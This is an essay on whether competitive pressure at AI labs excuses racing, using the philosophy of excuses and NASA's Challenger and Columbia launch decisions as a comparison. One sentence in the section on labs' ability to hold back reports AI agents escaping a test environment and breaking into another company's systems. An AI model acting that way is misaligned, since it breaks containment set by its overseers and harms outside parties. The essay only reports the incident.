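# Competitive Pressure in AI Labs as Structural Cause or Chosen Strategy

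## What the appeal to competition claims

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have publicly warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm, but have continued to build it quickly. When critics ask why, the leaders usually point to competition. They argue that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals, who will build the same systems anyway, perhaps with less care.

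People appeal to competition to explain to outsiders why a lab released a model when it did, and also to argue that the people who made the decision shouldn't be blamed. The appeal can be a good explanation of the decision even if it is a poor defense of those people.

### The plea in its usual form

In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summed up the mood among AI developers: "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that also cited "intense competitive pressure".

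The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, can describe two labs that each choose whether to slow down or race. Each lab would most like to race while the other slows, and would least like to slow while the other races. Of the remaining two outcomes, each prefers that both slow, because that is safer than both racing. Racing is therefore better for each lab whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that both had slowed.

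The most careful version of the appeal is probably in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier editions committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations alone. It cites a "collective action problem", since the overall danger depends on many developers. If one of them paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely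 enough to prepare for, so its appeal is partly a forecast.

Other versions are blunter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN in June 2026 that he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries instead of companies: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". His claim is about humanity as a whole, and even if powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, one company's conduct could still affect when it comes or how safe it is.

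### Explaining a decision and excusing it

Suppose an employer gives a delivery driver eight hours to deliver 120 parcels, but the route takes nine at legal speeds. Drivers who finish late twice in a month lose shifts. One afternoon the driver passes a school at 40 miles an hour, where the limit is 30.

A structural explanation traces a decision to incentives, institutions and resources rather than to the character of the person deciding. The driver may be impatient, but that doesn't explain her speeding well if the calm drivers at the firm also speed and whoever took over her van would too. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, borrows an example from a classroom. A teacher announces in advance that exactly one student will get an A, and Mary gets it after writing an original and thoughtful final exam. The quality of her exam does not fully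 explain the grade, since Bob might have written a thoughtful one too. She got the A because hers was the best exam in a class with only one A to give. An explanation of her grade therefore has to include the grading rule, just as an explanation of the driver's speeding has to include her route.

A structural explanation of an action leaves room for choice. Haslanger describes a mother, Lisa, who quits her job because the family cannot afford childcare and women in her community earn less than men. Haslanger writes that quitting was Lisa's "only real option" given her place in the arrangement, but that the decision can still be rational and autonomous. Similarly, the schedule explains why the driver pressed the pedal, but she still pressed it herself, and whether anyone may blame her is a separate question.

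One way to escape blame is to justify the act, which means showing that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Suppose that one of the parcels holds a drug that a patient needs within minutes, and the street is empty. In *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, Duff says an act is justified when something cancels or outweighs the normally good reason not to do it. If the patient's need does that, the driver did nothing wrong. The deadline alone would hardly be enough, because delivering parcels on time matters little compared with a child's safety.

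An excuse leaves the act wrong but removes the blame for it. Suppose the dispatcher has threatened to have the driver beaten if she is late again. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (Bruno, 2022) discusses a similar case, in which a grocer fires a good employee under threat of violence from mobsters. On the standard view, the firing was wrong but blaming the grocer would be inappropriate. If the threat is too mild, however, the grocer is to blame, and if it is horrific enough, the firing was permissible. Bruno doubts that any threat in between would leave the act wrong and the grocer wholly blameless, and he argues that duress can change what a person ought to do in the first place. The border between justification and excuse is therefore less settled than the textbook definitions suggest.

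The driver in the original story faces a lesser threat, the loss of shifts. That matters to someone with rent to pay, but most people would say it gives her a partial excuse, which reduces the blame without removing it. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, grounds excuses in fairness and holds that fairness helps determine when compassion should temper blame. It would be unfair to judge this driver as harshly as one who speeds for fun.

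Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision and to accept consequences if the reasons fail. The driver has that duty toward the police officer who stops her and the parents outside the school, even if she has an excellent excuse. Duff writes that to offer an excuse is to "admit responsibility, but deny liability". Duff treats people who were not responsible agents at the time as a separate case, with insanity as the main example, and no executive who cites competition claims to have been in that position. The driver's employer still has to answer for the route, even though she answers for her speed.

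These distinctions help clarify the word "can't" in the plea. Duff imagines turning up late to a meeting and saying that he "couldn't get away" from his son's teacher. He could have walked out, but he means that he had good enough reason to stay. Likewise, the leading AI startups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. An executive who says "we can't slow down" is therefore making a claim about reasons, which could be either a justification or an excuse, though people speaking loosely don't separate the two. Anthropic's written version reads as a justification: a lone pause might leave the world less safe, in which case carrying on is right. An executive who says that the pressure was too strong to resist is offering an excuse, and so concedes that carrying on was wrong.

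### Four claims inside the plea

"The race made us do it, so do not blame us" rests on four separate claims:

- Pressure changed the decision. Without the rivals, the company would have decided differently.
- The company had no acceptable alternative. Every other course carried a cost that nobody could reasonably expect it to bear.
- Refusing would have changed nothing, because someone else would have done the same thing. This is the replacement argument.
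- The pressure came from outside. The company did not create the race that it cites, or help to create it.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Suppose the schedule did make the driver speed. She may still have had a decent alternative, such as calling the depot to have thirty parcels moved to another van, at the cost of an hour's pay. Or suppose the firm would certainly fire her for lateness and there is no other work in town, but she also drives at 40 past the school on Sundays, in her own car. Her options were as bad as she says, but they were not why she sped.

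Whether she would be replaced is just as independent of the rest. If she hands back the keys, another driver may take the van down the same street at the same speed, so her refusal would protect nobody. This could be true even if the post office has offered her a better job and she would lose nothing by refusing. But she might instead be the only person in town licensed to drive that van, in which case quitting would ruin her and also keep the van off the street.

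If she owns the business, and last year she painted "delivered within the hour" on the van to win customers from a competitor, then the pressure to speed comes from her own promise, not from outside. This is so even if she has to speed to keep the promise, dropping it would bankrupt her, and the competitor would speed in her place.

The same combinations can occur at a lab. One company might cut a week of safety testing because a rival has announced a launch, when waiting would have meant losing some publicity and little else. Another might be ruined by a year-long pause, yet be so far ahead that pausing would slow the whole field.

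How much a speaker has to prove depends on whether the appeal to competition is meant to explain, excuse or justify a decision. For an explanation, it is enough that pressure changed the decision. An excuse also requires that the speaker had no acceptable alternative, and it loses much of its force if the speaker created the pressure. It does not require replacement, so Dudley can be excused even if standing firm would have saved Ralph's job. A justification of Anthropic's kind depends heavily on what rivals would do, and it has to show that a company refusing alone could make matters worse, not just that its refusal would change nothing. Duff notes that philosophers disagree about whether a justification depends on the reasons a person acted on or only on the reasons that were available, so it is unclear whether a company really moved by ambition could still use this one.

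### Why NASA is the usual comparison

The losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 led to a well-documented dispute over whether organizational pressure excuses the managers who gave in to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the first accident believing she was looking at "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the National Archives, she found that NASA had followed its own decision procedure and had gradually come to treat a known flaw as an acceptable risk. She named this process the normalization of deviance.

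NASA's managers worked under production pressure, the pressure inside an organization to meet schedules, output targets or budgets, which competes with safety work. AI labs say they work under race pressure, the kind of production pressure that comes from fear of falling behind a rival. The shuttle record is therefore most useful for judging whether pressure changed decisions and what managers still had to answer for, and less useful for judging whether a rival would have done the same thing anyway.

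### A condition or a strategy

Observers of the AI labs disagree about how many of the four claims hold.

Some see the race as a condition that constrains every lab. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, companies with different founders and different public attitudes to risk. Haslanger's account predicts this, since it holds that people in similar positions tend to act alike whatever their histories and attitudes. Huamani and Chan point to two pressures on the labs, a White House that does not want to lose the American edge over China and Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI has said it will not do so in 2026. Axios adds that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI story. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives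 could make a slowdown unlikely even after its leaders have asked for one. On this view, a company that promises restraint it cannot keep to is only misleading people. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's rewritten policy, narrowly agreed, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also raised the concern that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

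Others see a strategy that the labs chose and could change. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said "Neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, as Axios reported. If Bores is right, the labs create some of the competitive pressure themselves.

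There is also some evidence that labs can hold back. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Anthropic commits that, if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Those who think the labs have no choice can answer that pausing after an accident, or from a safe lead, hurts a company's competitive position far less than holding back for a year with rivals close behind.

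Part of the disagreement is about how much a lead is worth. According to an article in Lawfare, the contest between the United States and China has no finish line and offers "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead". If the same were true of companies, a lab would gain little by racing while its rival slowed, which would remove one premise of the prisoner's dilemma. But the article is about military rivalry between states, and a company can turn a few months' lead into customers and investment, so its argument may apply only partly to labs.

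If competition forces the labs to race, replacing a lab's chief executive should change little, and the labs should welcome a rule that slows all of them equally. If racing is a strategy, different leaders in the same position should make different choices, and at least some labs should resist such a rule. OpenAI's conduct gives some support to each view. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped shape the language of the petition for a coordinated slowdown, but Bores accuses OpenAI of fighting the audits.

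## How schedule pressure shaped decisions at NASA

NASA's space shuttles were reusable spacecraft that carried crews and cargo into orbit from 1981 to 2011. Two were destroyed in flight, killing all fourteen people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart over Texas while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. An official panel investigated each accident, and both panels concluded that schedule pressure had contributed. Their records allow an unusually close test of the plea's first claim, that pressure changed the decision, before we ask the same about AI labs.

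### The promise of cheap, frequent flights

The pressure began with the way NASA had sold the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that the shuttle's approval process in 1972 produced "unreasonable expectations, even myths" about what it would do. NASA had promised "routine and economical" spaceflight, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Keeping costs down depended on flying often, because a shuttle needs a large permanent workforce however rarely it flies, and more flights lower the cost of each one.

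In July 1982 President Reagan made the shuttle the country's main launch system for military and civilian missions. NASA also sold cargo space to satellite companies, and the government expected its prices to compete internationally, mainly with Europe's Ariane rocket. These customers had launch dates, so NASA now had to fly a certain number of missions a year, on time.

NASA never came close to flying the Shuttle as often as it planned. One early plan was for a flight every week. By 1985 NASA had reduced the goal to 24 flights a year by 1990, but it flew only nine that year, and those nine already strained the system. It scheduled 15 for 1986, but the Rogers Commission thought it could not have flown that many.

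The schedule strained NASA's crew training, parts supply and workforce. Its two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had received only 65% of its spare parts by the date when the stock should have been complete. Technicians therefore took parts from other shuttles, including 45 for Challenger before its last flight, and each swap risked damage. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. On January 6, 1986, fatigue contributed to a shuttle's loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned liftoff.

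The pace of flights affected what managers knew about Challenger's booster, though it didn't make the booster fail. NASA held its top-level safety review for Challenger on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors found fresh damage to that shuttle's booster seals four days after the review.

### How managers came to accept a burning seal

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each one as a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings circled each joint between cases to keep the burning gas inside, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

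A test in 1977 showed that the pressure bent the metal so that the gap opened instead of closing. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center that managed the boosters, objected strongly. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the bending would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once pressure had built up, and it reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup whose failure could kill the crew. Three months later NASA waived its rule requiring a backup.

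Meanwhile, shuttles were coming home with damaged rings.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Managers left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded first rings in two joints | NASA approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might recur |
| January 1985, at 53°F, the coldest launch so far | Gas blew past first rings, and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
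| April 1985 | A first ring near the nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the second ring eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the February 1984 flight, they were working out how much burning the rings could survive. Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and it had found in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Managers treated the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin.

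The April 1985 flight then lost almost twice the calculated maximum. Managers blamed a leak test that had used too little air pressure to reveal a bad seal, and raised the pressure. But high-pressure air also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The Rogers Commission later found that damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% of flights to 56% after the first increase in test pressure, and to 88% after the second.

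The normalization of deviance that Vaughan described happens one flight at a time. Engineers find unexpected damage, study it, and conclude that the flight survived with a margin of safety, so managers approve another flight. They now expect that damage, and only something worse will surprise them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which the players relax their standards because "we got away with it last time".

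People inside both organizations protested. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in July 1985 that a failure of the seal between two cases would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" and recommended faster work on a fix, but they also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. A colleague of Boisjoly's wrote that some of the promising long-term fixes would take several years. The Rogers Commission found that management never called for keeping the shuttle grounded until the problem was solved.

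### The night before Challenger's launch

On January 27, 1986, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F at that hour, far colder than at any earlier launch. Cold stiffens rubber, and a stiff O-ring is slow to follow the metal as a gap opens. In a Thiokol bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real launch, engineers could rely on the second ring to seal only within about the first fifth of a second.

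At 8:45 that evening, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

Marshall's managers did not like the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had looked much worse, but could not quantify his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that NASA's launch rules contained no temperature limit for the joint, and that after 24 successful launches Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of the next. He recalled arguing that with such a rule "we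 may not be able to launch until next April".

Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the second ring would be in position if the first failed. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

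Lund later told the Rogers Commission that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do.

Data already available before the Challenger launch might have made the danger of cold weather clearer. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and among those, temperature made no obvious difference. Across all flights, damage had occurred on three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder.

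The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument, because Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, regarded it as settled at their level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference.

### Columbia and the space station date

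By the late 1990s the shuttle's main job was to build and supply the International Space Station. The shuttle program's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, while the station ran far over its own budget. The Board wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). NASA had to show that it could keep to schedules and costs, or construction might stop early. The test was the launch of Node 2, a connecting module for the station, which NASA had scheduled for February 19, 2004. Doubts about the date were "brushed aside". A member of the Board, in SpaceRef's *Beyond the Widget* (2004), called the date an arbitrary goal and recalled a screen saver that reminded staff of it.

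Columbia's last flight was a research mission with nothing to deliver to the International Space Station. But any problem serious enough to ground the shuttles would have delayed the launch of Node 2, a station module.

Less than a minute and a half after launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck Columbia's left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* explains that the shuttle's designers had considered foam loss dangerous because parts of the heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But foam had come off on many flights, and those shuttles had landed safely. According to Spaceflight Now, the Board found that foam came off this spot on seven of the 72 missions with usable images, including some cases NASA had missed. Even so, nobody had seen such a large piece of debris hit a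 shuttle so late in its ascent, according to a NASA case study (2011).

The head of the group that reviewed the launch footage asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to look into using military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. Procedures for this existed, but NASA had rarely used them. Spaceflight Now reported that this request for images was the first of three, and that the Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA's managers never pursued the images. They wanted engineers to show a formal need for them, but the engineers could hardly show how serious the damage was without seeing it. As at Thiokol, worried engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

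The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was sure that the pressure was real, describing it as "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement", but it was more cautious about the effects. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same spot as the piece that later struck Columbia had hit a booster, and managers let the next shuttle fly without resolving the problem. The Board found that the countdown to Node 2 may have begun to influence such decisions. It also found that managers worried during Columbia's flight about how the foam strike would affect the launch schedule. It did not find that anyone had refused the images to protect the date.

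The Board concluded that NASA had normalized foam strikes in the same way it had normalized O-ring damage. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that draws this parallel, so the conclusion supports her theory less than an independent finding would. The record of repeated foam losses does not depend on her theory, however.

### Direct and indirect pressure

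Under direct pressure, a manager believes a seal may well fail but approves the launch because he thinks keeping the date matters more. Under indirect pressure, the schedule changes what he counts as proof, and so how dangerous he believes the launch is. He wants a safe flight and approves the launch because nobody has shown him that the seal will fail.

The clearest case of direct schedule pressure in the Rogers Commission's record involves the Centaur booster, not the O-rings. NASA planned to carry two Centaurs into orbit inside the shuttle in May 1986 to send spacecraft toward Jupiter. Centaur used highly volatile fuel, and reviewers had raised several safety concerns. NASA had decided to make the military version, which would fly later, safer, but it did not approve the same improvements for the first two boosters because of the rush to launch in 1986. After the Challenger accident, it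 allotted more than $75 million to add those improvements and make other changes.

The evidence about the O-rings is more mixed. NASA signed the 1983 waiver of the backup rule less than a week before a launch. Two officials said the waiver was meant to let that shuttle fly, but the man who signed it denied any connection. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". That is direct pressure, though it came from the customer as much as from the schedule. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

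The same managers had also delayed launches. They had called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds only hours before the conference. In 1985 NASA canceled a mission already on the pad, days before launch, because one of its satellites had a fault, and had to rearrange several later flights. After a shuttle blew a tire on landing in Florida that April, NASA stopped landing there until it had made improvements. People who put the schedule above everything would not have made these decisions. The canceled mission is weaker evidence, since even someone who cared nothing about the crew would have had reason to wait when a satellite was faulty.

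Early that evening, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch only until noon or the afternoon, which would have caused very little disruption. But a minimum of 53°F would have applied to every later launch too, and Florida has many cold mornings. In his remark about April, Mulloy was objecting to this rule and its effect on the winter's flights. Managers could accept a short delay for crosswinds without changing how they planned future launches, but a new temperature limit threatened the whole schedule, so they demanded much stronger evidence for it.

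If that reading is right, the pressure was mostly indirect. Lund's testimony supports that reading. Like Lund, Boisjoly said the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. He also felt that management was under a lot of pressure to launch, but he inferred this from the tone of the meeting and said he could not speak for the managers.

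It is harder to show that the schedule caused the reversal, because success can make people complacent even without a deadline. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* presents Vaughan's account, in which technical analysis and past flights had persuaded the staff that the shuttle was safe to fly. A program with 24 good launches and no deadline might also have asked for strong evidence before changing its rules. The schedule probably mattered most by making it so disruptive to ground the fleet until the engineers understood the seal that managers never seriously considered it. If so, the pressure had much of its effect by 1985, well before the conference. Blame is also harder to assign, since the managers that night may have sincerely believed they were not trading safety for a date.

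### Who set the schedules, and could they have changed them?

After the Challenger accident, rumors spread that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, perhaps so that the crew could appear live during the president's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone who had played a key role in the decision, and all of them denied under oath that there had been outside pressure. The commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision alone.

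Responsibility for the overall flight rate was more widely shared. The White House and Congress wanted frequent, cheap flights, and the country had come to rely on the shuttle as its main launch system. But NASA set the targets, and did not base them on its staff and equipment. It also added to its own workload. It never used its penalties against customers who changed their launch dates, and when one customer moved a single satellite, the cargo of four flights changed. In another case, NASA moved a commercial payload onto the next flight to please customers, and the following three or four flights slipped. "We did not have to," said the manager in charge of mission planning. NASA also volunteered for extra work. For example, it offered to retrieve two stranded satellites for their insurers, and flew the mission within ten months.

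The accident showed how much of the schedule NASA and the White House could change. The shuttle did not fly for 32 months. Reagan ended NASA's business of launching private satellites, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes several other steps that reduced the number of launches the country needed. The shuttle then flew 87 more missions in almost 15 years, or about six a year, a quarter of the old goal. An official could have proposed six flights a year in 1985, but it would have been politically difficult because it meant giving up the main economic argument for the shuttle.

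NASA had similar choices before Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how, in the 1990s, NASA's leaders could have ended major programs but chose to try to run all of them more cheaply. They could also postpone flights, and in fiscal year 1999 NASA deferred two shuttle flights and moved the money to the space station. The Node 2 date was harder to move because NASA had staked its credibility on it. In observations published by SpaceRef, reviewers of NASA's later return to flight also remarked on how hard it is for an agency to drop a public commitment. But people had still chosen that date and could have chosen another. Of these deadlines, only the one for the Centaur missions was beyond anyone's control, because the planets had to be in the right positions, and missing it would have meant waiting about a year.

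## Whether pressure excuses NASA's managers

Pressure contributed to the decision to launch Challenger, mostly by changing what managers counted as proof of danger. Whether it excuses them depends on what they believed that night. If they thought the seals might well fail, their excuse must be that they had no acceptable alternative to launching. If they thought the launch was safe, their excuse is ignorance, and the pressure matters only because it helps explain that ignorance. A manager can't offer both excuses for the same decision, because a threat can push someone into accepting a danger only if he sees the danger.

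### The case for misconduct

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls the explanation most people heard first, which the press drew from the Rogers Commission's report. In this account, budget cuts had forced NASA to operate like a business. Its managers, under extraordinary pressure to launch on time, knowingly took a chance that engineers had warned them against, and they broke NASA's rules by keeping the argument from their superiors.

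This reading fits the "amoral calculator" model, a general theory of why organizations break the law. Vaughan describes the model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* in order to criticize it. In this model, managers compare what they stand to gain with the likely penalty, and break the law if the gain is larger. A standard example is the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw. Ford officials valued a human life at $200,000, calculated that accidents would cost less than a redesign, and went ahead with production.

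If NASA's managers made a calculation like that, pressure excuses very little. The grocer who fired an employee could at least point to the mobsters' threats. Thiokol's managers risked displeasing a customer, and Marshall's risked losing launch dates. Few people would think avoiding either harm justified risking seven lives.

### Vaughan's case for a mistake

Vaughan started from the same reading. She chose Challenger as a case for a book on organizational misconduct because NASA's managers appeared to have broken rules. Davies (1996) reports in *Risk in the rules* that, partway through a research year at Oxford, Vaughan realized she "had made a tremendous mistake". She had checked the three most controversial supposed violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had done what the rules allowed in each case.

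She then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 on. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified before the Rogers Commission, whose public testimony was lopsided. According to Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, some engineers favored launching, but the commission called only those who had opposed it. The Thiokol engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had also recommended accepting the risk on earlier flights.

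Vaughan argues that managers and engineers shared a belief that the joint was safe enough, and that three demands of the job made that belief hard to challenge. First, the Apollo program had required numbers behind every engineering claim, so engineers couldn't stop a launch on a hunch. Second, cost and schedule made it hard to halt flights to find out why the rings were burning when the available data indicated they would hold. Third, people who had followed every procedure felt they had done everything that safety required. Pressure affected engineers as well as managers, and Vaughan says it did so "at a prerational level", before anyone consciously weighed the schedule against the crew's lives. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe.

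Vaughan also points out that every launch had a morning and an afternoon window, and that forecasters expected between 40 and 50°F by the afternoon. Calculating managers who thought a morning launch was unsafe would surely have waited, since the delay was only a few hours. This is decent evidence that the managers sincerely believed the morning launch was safe, though it is weaker than it looks, because the afternoon would still have been colder than Thiokol's proposed minimum of 53°F, and delaying because of the cold would have meant conceding that temperature mattered.

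The evidence against a deliberate gamble is strong, but Vaughan's conclusion, "mistake, not misconduct", leaves out carelessness, which lies between the two. Someone can follow every rule, mean no harm and still be to blame for failing to take a warning seriously.

### Why she doubts that punishment deters

The threat of a penalty can deter someone who is deciding whether to do wrong, but it has much less effect on someone who thinks he is doing his job properly, because he doesn't expect a penalty. Vaughan concludes that once an organization treats a dangerous practice as normal, punishing individuals will do little to stop the next person.

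Vaughan cites several studies of organizations and managers that broke rules. Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. Weisburd and colleagues followed white-collar offenders for 126 months after prison and found no sign that prison had deterred them. Surveys by Paternoster and Simpson found some deterrent effect in some situations. These studies apply to NASA only by analogy, since by her own account its managers broke no rules.

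Her other reason is that a replacement inherits the same goals, budget and information as the person who was fired. The Columbia accident seems to support this. *This Is Not Normal* (Hond, 2025) describes a NASA luncheon after that second accident where a woman broke into tears and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again."

None of this shows that the managers were blameless. Vaughan calls punishment "appropriate" and writes that people "must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm". She mentions restitution and public accountability as reasons to punish even when it deters nobody. Her argument is also compatible with deterrence at an earlier stage, because a manager who knows he will have to answer for dismissing a warning has a reason to investigate it before deciding it is weak. Her preferred remedy relies partly on that effect. She wants regulators to visit often,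 because outsiders may notice what insiders take for granted, and to keep penalties in reserve as leverage.

### Responsibility at the top

Vaughan writes in an article for firefighters that top decision makers are "irrevocably responsible for safety". They set goals and allocate money and staff, and the effects "trickle down" to the people who do the dangerous work. After NASA made promises to Congress, its continued funding came to depend on meeting the schedule. "No one had to tell them the schedule was important; they knew," Vaughan writes of the engineers and managers.

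In her paper on rational choice, she says that powerful people in NASA, Congress and the White House "set up the tragedy" by making routine, economical flight a priority, giving more work to contractors, and putting civilians on the shuttle to promote the agency. She says the shift to contractors left NASA's engineers with less hands-on work and far more paperwork. *Accountability in the Public Sector*, another study of the accident, likewise faults the Rogers Commission for focusing too narrowly on technical and managerial causes, and traces the accident partly to NASA's efforts to satisfy conflicting political expectations.

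James Beggs, who ran NASA in the early 1980s, chose to add to the pressure on the managers at Marshall. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he pressed his managers to vastly expand the shuttle's schedule because he was convinced that a successful shuttle would win support for the space station he wanted to build.

Vaughan clears the managers of misconduct because they meant no harm, broke no rules and thought their decisions normal. But she says the same of the people above them, whose decisions were also "absent intent to do harm or violate laws". If good intentions excuse a manager at Marshall, they also excuse Beggs. He could then blame the White House, which could blame Congress, and nobody would be responsible for the schedule.

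She can avoid this only if responsibility at the top rests on something other than intent, most naturally the duties of the job. Someone who sets an organization's goals has a duty to match them with its resources, and he can fail in that duty even if he knows nothing about O-rings. NASA's leaders could see that they had promised more flights than they could support. Vaughan suggests that regulators could hold top administrators accountable even without a "smoking gun", by requiring them to bring goals and resources into line.

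The same reasoning applies, however, to the booster managers lower down. Their job was to judge whether the boosters were safe, so they have to answer for that judgment, as Beggs does for the schedule. Vaughan's account therefore moves some of the blame upward without excusing everyone below. Blaming Beggs also does not automatically reduce the blame on the managers, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death.

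### Culture and power

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are bound to happen. In an afterword to the 1999 edition, he objected that explaining the Challenger disaster by culture hides the use of power. This matters for blame because nobody in particular stands out if a whole workplace drifted into a false belief, whereas if some people made others give way, those people have more to answer for and the people who gave way have a better excuse.

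Much of what happened at the conference fits Perrow's objection. Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers after Marshall, their customer, objected, and they didn't need to share NASA's culture to understand that Marshall wanted a different answer.

Other scholars object more broadly to how organizations talk about "safety culture". Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, quote Susan Silbey's warning that such talk "obscures the different interests and power relations" in an organization and often leaves low-level workers responsible for what happened. This objection does not fit Vaughan well, since she directs attention to the top of the organization. Silbey (2009) lists her, along with Perrow, among the sociologists who take a critical view of safety culture if they address it at all.

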